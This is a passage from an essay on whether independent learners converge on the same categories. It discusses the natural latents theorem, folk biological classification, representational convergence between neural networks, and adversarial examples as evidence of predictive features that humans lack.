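- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent given L. Someone who knows L learns nothing more about X2 by looking at X1.
- Redundancy: L can be worked out from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone.

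A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. If X1 and X2 are well-separated portions of the gas, a thermometer in either gives the temperature (redundancy). Once we know the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one portion give no information about those in the other (mediation).

Many variables meet only one of the two conditions. The complete state of the first portion mediates, since anyone who knows it learns nothing more by looking at that portion, but the second portion does not reveal it. We can tell from either portion whether the gas is hotter than 20 degrees, but knowing only this leaves the two correlated, since an exact temperature reading from one would still improve our guess about the other. A natural latent meets both conditions, so it contains everything that the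 parts have in common and nothing else.

Often no natural latent exists. A mother's height is evidence about her adult daughter's, but no quantity that accounts for the connection can be determined precisely from either woman's height alone. The theorem does not guarantee agreement between learners in such cases.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that if X1 alone determines L, X2 alone also determines L, and X1 and X2 are independent given M, then M determines L.

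The proof uses the independence of X1 and X2 given M. Once M is known, anything we work out from X1 alone is independent of anything we work out from X2 alone. We can work out L from either, so L is independent of itself given M. Let p be the probability, given M, that L has some particular value. By independence, the probability that we get this value from both X1 and X2 is p × p. But both always give the same value of L, so this probability is also p. So p = p², and p must be 0 or 1. Given M, every possible value of L is therefore either certain or impossible, which means that M determines L.

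Any variable M that Bob uses to explain the connection between X1 and X2 determines Alice's natural latent L. Bob might describe the gas by the average energy of its molecules, or by something far more elaborate, but if his variable accounts for the connection between the two portions, it determines the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell present this as a partial answer to Quine's point that theories can agree on every observation and still differ completely in their internal structure.

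No weaker conditions would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X1 as his explanatory variable, since X1 and X2 are trivially independent given X1. He could use X2 in the same way. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be computable from X1 alone and from X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee holds in only one direction, as with the isotopes of hydrogen. But if Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each agent's variable determines the other's. The variables then differ only in the names of their values, so wherever those values serve as categories, the agents sort things into the same groups.

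### A cluster with ten properties

A tight property cluster comes close to meeting both conditions. Suppose the four-property model, with its hidden cause and two groups, is extended to ten properties. Let X1 be the first five and X2 the other five. Mediation holds exactly, because the model makes the properties independent within each group. Redundancy holds only approximately, because five properties don't identify the group with certainty. Guessing the group from the majority of five properties is wrong about 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when guessing from one.

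Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for such errors, which they measure in bits of uncertainty. If M mediates exactly between the two parts, and each part leaves at most e bits of uncertainty about L, then M leaves at most 2e. For a variable with two equally common values, like our hidden cause, complete uncertainty is one bit. Five properties leave about 0.043 bits, so any variable of Bob's that fully explains the connection between the two sets of five leaves at most 0.086. The best possible guess at the hidden cause from Bob's variable would therefore be wrong at most 4.3 per cent of the time.

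| Properties in each part | Wrong guesses about the hidden cause from one part | Wrong guesses from Bob's variable, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 47% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 1.4% |

With one property in each part, the guarantee is hardly better than a coin toss. It becomes useful when each part has enough properties to identify the cause almost on its own. This is a reason to expect learners to agree more about kinds with many connected properties, such as mallards or gold, than about kinds with few.

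Redundancy also helps learners agree even when they notice different features. Suppose one group identifies birds by five features of their calls and another by five features of their plumage, all produced by the same hidden cause. If both groups classify each bird by the majority of the features they use, they will disagree on fewer than 2 birds in 100, although they use none of the same features.

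The same reasoning applies to what the members of a kind are like, as well as to which things belong to it. In an example of Wentworth and Lorell's, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with a second batch of a thousand flips. The two results nearly always agree, unless the coin is close to fair. Each batch leaves on average about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other, so by the theorem the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

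We can think of each mallard as a coin flip, and of how common a trait is among mallards as the coin's bias. Two naturalists who each examined a separate set of five hundred mallards would then describe the species in much the same way. They need large samples, though. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the bounds are much better when a thousand rolls of a die are treated as two batches of five hundred than when each roll is treated as a separate part.

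### Do the learners already predict alike?

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X1 and X2. In the convergence argument, learners find certain categories because those categories help them predict. The theorem instead starts with learners who already make the same predictions and shows that we can translate between their categories. It therefore does not explain how learners come to predict alike.

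In Goodman's riddle, if X1 and X2 contain only emeralds that someone examines before t, a green speaker and a grue speaker assign the same probabilities to all of them. The theorem then applies, but it only guarantees a translation that the speakers already had. If X2 contains emeralds that no one examines until later, the speakers disagree about X2, so the theorem does not apply and cannot give either speaker a reason to change their mind.

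Real learners will rarely agree exactly, so it matters how much disagreement the result can survive. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives an example in which a tiny disagreement breaks it. A channel carries messages a million bits long. Alice is almost certain that the output is an exact copy of the input. Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^(−50), or about one in a quadrillion.

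Alice's and Bob's distributions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, which is tiny compared with a million. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, because she thinks the input and output share all of it, while Bob's is empty, because he thinks they share nothing. Both latents meet the two conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

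They give a partial repair by building each agent's latent with a fixed recipe, which resamples each part of the system given the rest. In the example, the two agents still disagree about which values the latent is likely to take, but nearly agree about what each value would imply for the messages. The recipe works in general, but the authors call their bound on the remaining disagreement mediocre because it gets worse as the number of parts grows.

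Readers of the post questioned whether this is a fault. One compared it to a clever experiment that decides between two theories of how the brain works. The report might be short, but it should still change the concepts that researchers use. The example is also less of a problem than it seems for learners with shared experience. If Alice and Bob watched a single message go through, whichever of them was wrong would almost certainly change their mind at once, and their latents would then match. But emeralds from after t are like a channel that nobody has used yet, so shared experience can't yet settle a disagreement about them.

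Another gap concerns learners of unequal ability. A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* noted that extending the theorem to approximate agreement would be very powerful, since it would then cover an agent who can extract much more information from the data than another. The current theorem does not establish whether a doctor's concepts contain those of a patient who predicts the course of an illness less well.

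### Do they divide the world in the same way?

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same X1 and X2. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024), for example, gives two agents the same spreadsheet, with a case in each row and a feature in each column, so neither agent has to decide what the columns should be.

Some differences in the columns don't matter. The ten properties in our model can be split into two sets of five in 126 ways, and the figures in the table are the same for all of them. How a learner describes each part internally doesn't matter either. If Bob records the first five properties in a strange code that he can reverse, X1 contains the same information as before, so the natural latent is the same. A learner with an odd vocabulary can therefore have an ordinary natural latent, as long as the vocabulary doesn't mix the parts and the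 learner makes the usual predictions.

A natural latent can be lost when new variables mix the parts of a system. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe two particles on a line that are always either both on the left of some point or both on the right. If we describe the pair by the position of each particle, either position reveals which side they are on. Physicists often use the pair's centre of mass and the distance between the particles instead, and these two numbers may share no information. Both descriptions are complete, but the shared side is a natural latent only in the first.

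We can do the same to the ten properties. Suppose Alice records all ten, while Bob records the first five and, for each of the other five, only whether it matches its partner in the first five. Bob's record contains the same information, since he can reconstruct Alice's from it. But a pair matches with probability 0.82 in both groups, so he can't learn anything about the hidden cause from the five "match" entries alone. We can infer the cause from either half of Alice's record with an error rate below 1 per cent, whereas guessing from the second half of Bob's is no better than tossing a coin. The hidden cause is therefore not a natural latent for Bob's record.

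Copied properties also cause trouble, as they did for category utility. Suppose an eleventh property is unrelated to the hidden cause, and X1 lists it in centimetres and X2 in inches. Either part is then enough to determine it, so the natural latent has to include it. The learner now has a group for each combination of the hidden cause and the copied measurement, instead of just two groups.

Wentworth replied to the critics that the structure of the world provides a way to divide it. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to group nearby things into parts and to avoid variables that combine the states of distant places. Redescribing each place separately does not matter, for the reason just given.

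This is a good answer for gases and gears. It even counts a little against "grue" on Goodman's definition, since whether anyone has examined a stone, unlike its colour, is partly a fact about other places. But locality is a guide to which variables to use, not to what to expect of them after t. It is also less helpful for kinds whose properties are not spread out in space. For instance, it's not obvious how to divide a disease's symptoms, usual course and response to a drug by location. And one of the most useful variables in physics, the centre of mass, combines particles that may be far apart.

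### Does Bob have the category?

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem shows only that Bob's variable contains the information in Alice's. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that this may be of no practical use. Some mathematical functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If Bob stored the output of such a function instead of the hidden cause, his variable would determine Alice's, but nobody could work hers out from it. When people say that two learners share a concept, they usually mean that translating between them would be fairly easy. Wentworth agreed with this criticism and said that it had become his main focus. The 2025 theorem is still about information, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would have to find out which words refer to which latents, which is hard.

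A learner can also have the right information without having anything we would call a category. Bob's variable could be X1, the list of the first five properties, which he remembers for each thing and uses to predict the rest. X1 determines the hidden cause almost perfectly, but Bob has never sorted anything into groups.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that learners with limited memory will tend to keep only the natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between the parts. The ten-property model supports this. Remembering a thing's first five properties takes about 3.3 bits on average, while remembering only which group most of them indicate takes one bit. Either way, the learner's best guess about each of the other five properties will be right about 89 per cent of the time, so a learner with little memory to spare has a good reason to keep only the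 category. This source of agreement differs from Franklin-Hall's bottlenecks, which depend on inquirers with different aims finding the same category useful.

But this argument is informal and not part of the theorem. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted in 2023 that no theorem yet showed that learners under some kind of pressure would come to use natural abstractions, and the 2025 paper does not prove one. A natural latent could also exist but be too hard to find. A commenter on their review said that a claim about what all minds learn needs a theory of learning, including which abstractions a learner could find with a reasonable amount of data and computation.

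Natural latents with many possible values raise a further problem. Any small patch of a gear is enough to measure its speed and temperature, and also their sum and difference in some chosen units. The speed and temperature can be calculated from the sum and difference, so both pairs contain the same information. Wentworth expects nearly all minds to use speed and temperature, because he thinks natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set instead of shading into one another. Chan, Lang and Jenner reply that the mathematics defines only the shared information as a whole and does not divide it into separate concepts. Two learners could therefore translate each other perfectly even if one had a category of fast gears and the other had a category of gears whose speed and temperature add up to a lot. The problem does not arise for our hidden cause, which has only two values and so allows only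 one way of dividing things.

The theorem also needs a further result before it applies to general categories. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) notes that redness may be a natural latent over the parts of a marker, and also over the parts of a car, and asks what makes it the same redness in both. Categories such as "red thing" and "mallard" depend on an answer, because they treat different individuals as alike. The post proves a related theorem about latents that remain natural when the proportions in a mixture of distributions change, but leaves its bearing on redness for later work.

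Finally, it is unclear which minds the hypothesis covers. If the claim is only that "most" cognitive systems will agree, almost any failure to agree could count as an exception. Chan, Lang and Jenner report Wentworth's working answer as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would presumably include brains shaped by evolution and neural networks shaped by training. They thought evidence from such systems would do more than further theorems to settle whether the hypothesis is true, and Wentworth has called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim.

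## What have separate learners, human and artificial, converged on?

Most of the evidence on whether separate learners form the same categories comes from peoples who classified local plants and animals without learning from one another, and from neural networks trained by different laboratories.

A fair test of convergence would show the same things to learners that share no labels, training data or built-in similarity measure, and would compare their agreement with the level expected by chance. Nobody seems to have run a test that meets all these conditions. People share a visual system, and most neural networks learn from material that people made.

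### People sorting birds and mushrooms

In 1987 the anthropologist James Boster reported that American students with no training in ornithology sorted specimens of South American birds much as ornithologists and Jívaroan people in Peru did. Ludwig, in *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds*, describes a similar exercise in which the anthropologist Brent Berlin had his students sort museum skins of brightly coloured birds from several Amazonian species, including barbets and puffbirds. The students' groupings matched one another's, the ornithologists' and those of two Jívaroan peoples, the Huambisa and the Aguaruna.

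Agreement is often high outside the classroom too. Jared Diamond found in 1966 that the Fore people of New Guinea had 110 categories for local birds, 85 per cent of which corresponded exactly to scientific ones. Among the Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico, the figure was 61 per cent for basic categories of plants. For animals it ranged from 44 to 92 per cent, depending on how the researcher counted, so no single percentage measures how far people converge.

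The disagreements have several causes. The Tzeltal category *bol lu'* covers mushrooms that are inedible, poisonous or unknown, which have little in common except being useless as food. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala group bats with birds. Ludwig defends this category because bats and birds share much more than flight. Many have light bones and a high metabolism, eat fruit or insects, and spread seeds. Zoologists can accept this and still not use the category, because they want their categories to reflect ancestry.

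Ludwig explains the pattern by combining Slater's stable property clusters with Franklin-Hall's bottlenecks. A cluster may be stable only in one people's surroundings. For example, the Tzeltal recognise a group of small brown grassland mushrooms whose shared features may not go together elsewhere. Other clusters, like bats and birds, are stable almost everywhere but interest only some inquirers. Jaguars form a cluster that is stable wherever they live and useful to nearly everyone. A zoologist may identify them by descent, and a villager by how likely they are to attack, but both will pick out the same animals. Ludwig uses this example against conventionalists, who would expect people to agree only as far as they attend to the same properties.

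This evidence bears on steps 4 and 5 of the convergence argument, that learners who need induction find the categories that support it and that people did so. But all the learners were human. In *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, Atran (1998) traces the similarity between different peoples' classifications to universal features of human thought. The students and the Aguaruna also had the same kind of eyes, so they may have agreed because certain colours and shapes stand out to all humans.

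A case from southern India is harder to explain in this way. Botanists recognised seven species of the grass *Tripogon* in the Western Ghats, while local Irula people recognised eight. A comparison of the plants' DNA supported the eighth species. The properties the Irula noticed must therefore go together with genetic properties that played no part in their judgment. One grass is a small sample, but it supports step 1, that properties cluster, without relying on the human eye alone.

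*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues used 92 pictures of objects. For each pair of pictures, they measured how differently human brains responded, and they did the same with recordings from the part of the macaque brain that handles object recognition. The human and macaque differences were correlated within about a seventh of a second of a picture's appearing. Shared labels can't explain this correlation, because monkeys have no words for things. But humans and macaques inherited much of their visual system from a common ancestor, so testing whether independent learners converge requires learners with a different origin.

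### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. The network treats inputs with similar lists as alike, so its representations give it a measure of similarity, shaped by training. Researchers who compare two networks' representations are therefore testing whether the networks treat the same things as alike, which is a more basic question than whether they share categories.

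In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different designs, goals and types of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. It is a strong version of step 4 of the convergence argument. It also resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but concerns only networks.

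*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huh's team measured the similarity between vision and language models' representations. The team gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to a vision network and their captions to a language model trained without images. For each image, they found the ten others that the vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with the language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. The overlap tended to be greater for more capable language models.

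Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2, a vision network, with OpenLLaMA, a language model, and found a neighbour overlap of 0.135, or about 1.35 neighbours out of ten. That is nearly fourteen times the overlap expected by chance between two unrelated networks, which is slightly under 1 per cent, but the two networks still disagreed about most neighbours.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus about what the networks are converging on. Other researchers doubt whether the scores measure convergence at all.

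### Correcting for chance

Huh's team also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which starts from a table for each network showing how similar every item is to every other. CKA compares the two whole tables and gives a score between 0 and 1, so it is sensitive to how alike items are, whereas neighbour overlap depends only on which items are closest.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) of EPFL found two reasons why CKA can rise even when networks have not become more alike.

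One reason is that larger networks have longer lists of numbers for each item. If two networks each produced d independent random numbers for each of n items, their expected CKA score would be roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, they would score about 0.5 at 1,024 numbers per item and about 0.8 at 4,096, despite having nothing in common. Real networks' numbers are far from independent, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with size. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends on how many neighbours we compare, not on the length of the lists.

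The other reason is that networks process information in layers, each with its own representations. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two thirty-layer networks give 900 comparisons, and the highest of 900 chance scores will be higher than the highest of a few.

To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the items so that images were paired with the wrong captions, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and rescaled the scores so that the value exceeded by only 5 per cent of the shuffles became 0 and the maximum stayed at 1. For example, if the real score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2.

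They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision networks and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. The table gives the correlation between each similarity measure and the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall arrangement, after rotating one to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
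| Neighbour overlap | Which ten items are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are near one another. They found little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement of items, and no agreement on the distances between neighbours. They named this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's pupil Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things.

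The narrower claim may be enough for much of step 4. A learner can form a category of dogs if dogs lie closer to other dogs than to anything else, whatever the exact distances. Kleinberg's theorem also posed the least difficulty for tight clusters, where learners using different rules still form the same groups. But learners who disagree about distances can draw a category's boundary in different places, so they may agree more readily on central cases than on boundaries.

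### How fine is the agreement?

In a collection of only 1,024 items, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car may be matched with whatever other car is there, and two networks could then agree merely because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues therefore searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million items, after removing near-duplicates. The overlap between DINOv2's and OpenLLaMA's nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

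In their example, the vision network searching a large collection can find a car in the same pose as the first, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they are different. The researchers concluded that vision and language networks agree about broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Two vision networks, by contrast, kept agreeing as the collection grew.

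To interpret these figures, suppose two networks agree perfectly about which group each item belongs to but arrange the members within each group in unrelated ways. If every group has 75 members, each network chooses an item's ten neighbours from the other 74, and on average the choices overlap by 10/74, or 0.135. Agreement on about fourteen groups, and on nothing finer, would therefore produce the original score. We can do the same calculation for the other scores Koepke and colleagues report.

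| Items searched | Neighbours compared | Overlap | Group size that would produce it | Number of such groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 75 | 14 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 18 | 56 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | about 1,250 | about 12,000 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | about 1,000 | about 15,000 |

If the networks had agreed on only fourteen groups, the overlap in the large collection would have been about 0.00001, not 0.008. So although the score is lower in the larger test, it is evidence of finer agreement. Twelve thousand groups could separate many everyday categories, not just animals from vehicles. The model is crude, since real groups differ in size and contain smaller groups, and the 15 million items also came from a different source. Even so, the lower score is compatible with the networks sharing a great many categories but not agreeing within them.

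The original trend, in which better language models matched vision networks more closely, looks weaker than the agreement. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with recent language models, better models no longer matched vision networks much more closely. If step 4 is right, improvement should bring learners together, at least until they have found the categories worth finding. The trend could have levelled off because language models have reached that point, or because captions leave out what a vision network needs to tell one car from another. Koepke and colleagues also tried richer captions, but these did not produce fine-grained agreement.

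### Neighbours, links and distances

The EPFL comparison changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap covers small groups of items and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole collection and uses them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate these two differences. They needed a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances, so for each network they joined all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total link length. They then counted the links that the two networks' trees shared. This overlap also remained after correction for chance, and it generally rose with model size.

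They then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two networks. This reduced the agreement by an amount that depended on how strict the penalty was. On their middle setting, a shared link whose lengths differ by 1 per cent gets only about 37 per cent of the credit, and on the strictest setting it gets almost none. We should hardly expect separate learners to match so precisely, so the failure at those settings is only weak evidence against shared categories.

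Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question whether the tree measures anything new. Every such tree must include the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and in their data about 88 per cent of the links the two trees shared were of this kind. The supposedly global measure therefore mostly repeats the local one.

They also reopened the question that the EPFL team had seemed to settle. The correction sets the chance level at the best match among all layers of the shuffled data, and for CKA this level can rise with network size. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of the individual models, without comparing them with a vision network. When they compared fixed layers instead, such as the middle or last, CKA still rose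 with model size after correction. The present evidence therefore leaves open whether global convergence is real.

Shi and colleagues think researchers reached rival conclusions because they used tests of different strength. If two networks have the same distances between items, they also have the same order of distances, and if they have the same order, each item has the same neighbours in both. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, if one network's distances are 1, 2 and 3 and the other's are their squares, 1, 4 and 9, the order and the neighbours are the same, but a measure such as CKA could show a difference.

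If two learners agree on the order of all distances, and both build categories by repeatedly joining the two closest groups, measured between their nearest members, they will make the same joins in the same order. They could still disagree about when to stop, and so about whether ducks and geese are one category or two. This is close to the pattern de Canson described for diseases, in which interests determine which of several nested groupings we use.

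Shi and colleagues also explain why learners with different goals might show this pattern. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that two learners trained for certain different goals learn the same relation between items but stretch it differently, so with enough data they agree on order but not on distance. Tests within the model confirmed the main predictions, but results from ordinary trained networks contradicted several of them. The proof therefore shows that step 4 could hold in this form, but not that it does in real networks.

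### What untrained networks already share

Shuffling the items measures how much agreement arises when two networks' representations are unrelated, but it can't show whether agreement above that level comes from learning or from a similarity measure built into the networks' design. Telling these apart requires untrained networks.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared how fourteen language models represented 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, then repeated the comparison with untrained networks that had random weights. The average similarity, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.864 for the untrained networks and 0.612 for the trained ones, so training had made the networks less alike by this measure.

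Usama and Chang did not use the EPFL correction, and part of the higher score could be chance. In the example with random numbers, two networks with 4,096 numbers for each of 800 problems would score about 0.84. But chance cannot explain the neighbour overlap, which was 0.592 for the untrained networks and 0.435 for the trained ones. The untrained networks did put the same problems near one another. They were all transformers, the design behind most current language models, and Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to features that transformers share. Presumably any transformer represents two similarly worded problems alike, whatever its settings.

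This is a version of the problem that people's shared eyes raise. Learners built in the same way may agree before they have seen any evidence, so a raw similarity score between two transformers is weak support for step 4.

Usama and Chang go further and conclude that what trained models still share comes from their common design and data, and is not evidence of a common model of reality. Their numbers don't establish this, because they measure how much the networks agreed but not what they agreed about. Untrained networks might all group two problems together because the wording is similar, while trained ones group problems together because they are about friction. The score could then fall even though shared understanding had grown. The comparison between images and captions should be less affected by this, since a photograph and a sentence have no wording in common.

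Agreement can also come from shared failure. The trained models represented problems more similarly when most of them got the answer wrong (0.897) than when most got it right (0.830). We would expect the reverse if they were converging because they had found the truth. Mathematics did show the expected pattern, with similarity of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that successful models have to do arithmetic similarly because there are few correct ways to do it, whereas there are many ways to reason well about everyday situations. They offer this only as an explanation after the fact, but it fits Magnus's idea that successful inquirers must share a category when no classification without it would work.

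### Models of atoms

Chemistry is a better place to look for learners that have found real structure, because the elements are the best examples of natural kinds. Researchers at Imperial College London compared seven models that predict the forces between atoms and found that they recovered the same periodic ordering of the elements.

How much this shows depends on what the models received as input. A model of forces usually starts with a label for each atom's element, so agreement on the division of matter into elements would not be a discovery. If the label is an arbitrary code, a model could learn that sodium behaves like potassium only from how the atoms push and pull on their neighbours. But if the designers also supplied each element's row and column in the periodic table, or a list of its chemical properties, information about such resemblances would already be in the input.

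With bare labels, the result would support steps 1 to 4 in one domain, since the arrangement of electrons is known to cause the resemblances between elements. It would also bear on step 5, because Mendeleev worked out a similar ordering from atomic weights and chemical reactions before electrons were discovered. But the models are not fully independent of one another or of us. Such models generally learn from forces that physicists have calculated using quantum mechanics, not from measurements of atoms, and different teams often use the same sets of calculations.

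### Does similar geometry mean shared categories?

Suppose one network has learned the months of the year and another the hours on a clock face. Each might arrange its twelve items in an evenly spaced ring, with the same distances between items in both networks. So a shared arrangement does not by itself determine what the items are about.

Landau and Keren (2026) make a version of this point against the Platonic hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in the 1980s. If a certain state occurs in an animal's brain when it sees a dog, we may want to say that the state represents dogs. But a horse in bad light may produce the same state. We then have to explain why the state represents dogs and is mistaken when a horse causes it, rather than representing dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light and being correct both times. Listing the state's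 causes cannot settle this, because both descriptions fit the list.

The same difficulty arises for categories. Two networks may arrange 1,024 photographs identically and still classify the next one differently, for example if one sorts by green and the other by grue.

Landau and Keren see the EPFL result as a practical illustration of Fodor's problem, because larger networks have more chances for accidental agreement. The two problems seem separate, though, because shuffling can remove accidental agreement, while Fodor's question would remain even if two networks agreed perfectly and for good reasons.

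Geometry is also more informative than the example of months and hours suggests. A ring of twelve evenly spaced points fits onto another in 24 ways, but an irregular arrangement may fit in only one. Ramidi and Scharp report an experiment by Dominik Schnaus and colleagues, who tried to match ten categories of images with ten words using only the distances within each set. They checked every possible pairing, more than three million in all, and the best fit matched up to all ten correctly. This is a striking case of weak convergence, but people had chosen the ten categories beforehand, so it does not show that either network would have picked them out without help.

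Landau and Keren propose looking at what a network does with its representations, since what a state represents may depend on how the rest of the system uses it. Part of Usama and Chang's study does this. They trained a simple program to predict, from one model's representations, whether that model would answer a problem correctly. When they applied the program to other models, it was right 66 per cent of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 63 per cent of the time, so the models shared only a little of this information. When they deleted the information from the models, between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of the answers changed. The models therefore hardly used what they shared, and a learner does not have a category in the sense that step 4 requires if it does not use the information for prediction.

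### Human data

Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks trained on text, images and sound share much of their structure, but deny that this reveals a fundamental level of reality. They suggest that the shared structure may instead reflect the conditions under which people on Earth produce all the data. People write about things they can see and handle, and they photograph and record much the same things. A network trained on any of this material would learn about the world at a human scale and from a human point of view.

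Language models are the clearest case of learners whose categories are not independent of ours. They learn from text in which people have already sorted animals into dogs and wolves, and illnesses into colds and flu. Agreement between a language model and a person is therefore no evidence for step 5. Agreement between two language models is only weak evidence for step 4, because they often learn from much the same text.

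Some of the vision networks in the EPFL study learned from images with human labels or with captions, so they too received human categories. Two other families, DINOv2 and MAE, learned from images without labels. MAE networks, for instance, learn by filling in missing patches of a picture. When such a network places images of dogs near each other, and a language model does the same with captions about dogs, the vision network cannot have learned the grouping from anyone's words. This is the best evidence for step 5 from the comparisons of vision and language models.

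Even these networks, however, learned from photographs taken by people. People photograph whole dogs, usually in the middle of the frame, and seldom the back half of a dog and part of a fence, so their choices have already separated dogs from other things before a network sees the images. Ramidi and Scharp want ways to distinguish structure that any learner would find from structure that appears because people gathered the data. For vision networks, one way would be to train them on footage from cameras that nobody aimed and see whether they still represent dogs as similar to one another.

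## Are there predictive categories that humans lack?

Step 4 of the convergence argument could be true and step 5 false. If the world contains predictive patterns that people have missed, learners who need induction might all find categories that support it, but not the ones people use. The best evidence for such patterns comes from a weakness of image-recognition networks.

### Pictures that fool networks

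Adding a faint, carefully calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda can make a network that had recognised the panda label it a gibbon, though people see no difference. In one well-known case the network did this with 99.3 per cent confidence. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and at first they attributed the errors to noise, meaning accidental patterns in one set of training pictures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) recounts how this explanation became hard to believe when pictures designed to fool one network also fooled others with different designs and training sets, and even produced the same wrong labels.

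Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks were responding to patterns that do help predict what a picture shows. They call any numerical measurement of a picture, such as how furry it looks, a feature. Suppose the correct label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the feature f is scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over pictures x is above zero, which means f tends to be higher for dogs than for cats. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst possible small change to every picture.

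A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose we take 100 faint readings from a picture of a dog or a cat. Each averages +0.2 for dogs and −0.2 for cats, but varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. One reading identifies the animal correctly 58 per cent of the time, and the average of all 100 nearly 98 per cent of the time. A network trained only to get labels right would do better with these readings than with a visible feature, such as ear shape, that was right 90 per cent of the time. But an opponent who shifts every reading by 0.4 in the wrong direction, less than half a standard deviation, reduces the average's accuracy to about 2 per cent.

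### The 2019 experiments

The MIT team worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including dogs, ships and trucks. They first trained a network to resist adversarial examples. For each photograph, they then adjusted an unrelated one until the resistant network represented the two in nearly the same way, and gave the adjusted picture the first photograph's label. The adjusted pictures therefore contained mainly the features that a resistant network uses. An ordinary network trained on them classified new photographs well and was harder to fool than usual. When the team used an ordinary network to guide the adjustments instead, a network trained on the resulting pictures classified well but was easy to fool.

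In the second experiment, which bears more directly on categories, the researchers altered each photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labeled it with that class. The labels looked like nonsense to a person, since a picture of a dog might be labeled "ship". The researchers chose the new class at random in one version and used the same new class for all photographs of a given original class in the other. In that second version, every dog might be labeled "ship", so the visible content would consistently indicate the wrong answer. They then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

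| Training pictures | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Correct on ordinary photographs from a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would have scored 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the networks must have learned something from the alterations that also holds for ordinary photographs. The fixed version presents a choice like Goodman's between green and grue, because two rules fit the training set: "call it a ship if it looks like a dog" and "call it a ship if it contains the faint ship pattern". A network that followed the first rule would have got nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. Unlike Goodman's miner, the researchers could test which rule the networks had learned,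 and they had largely followed the second.

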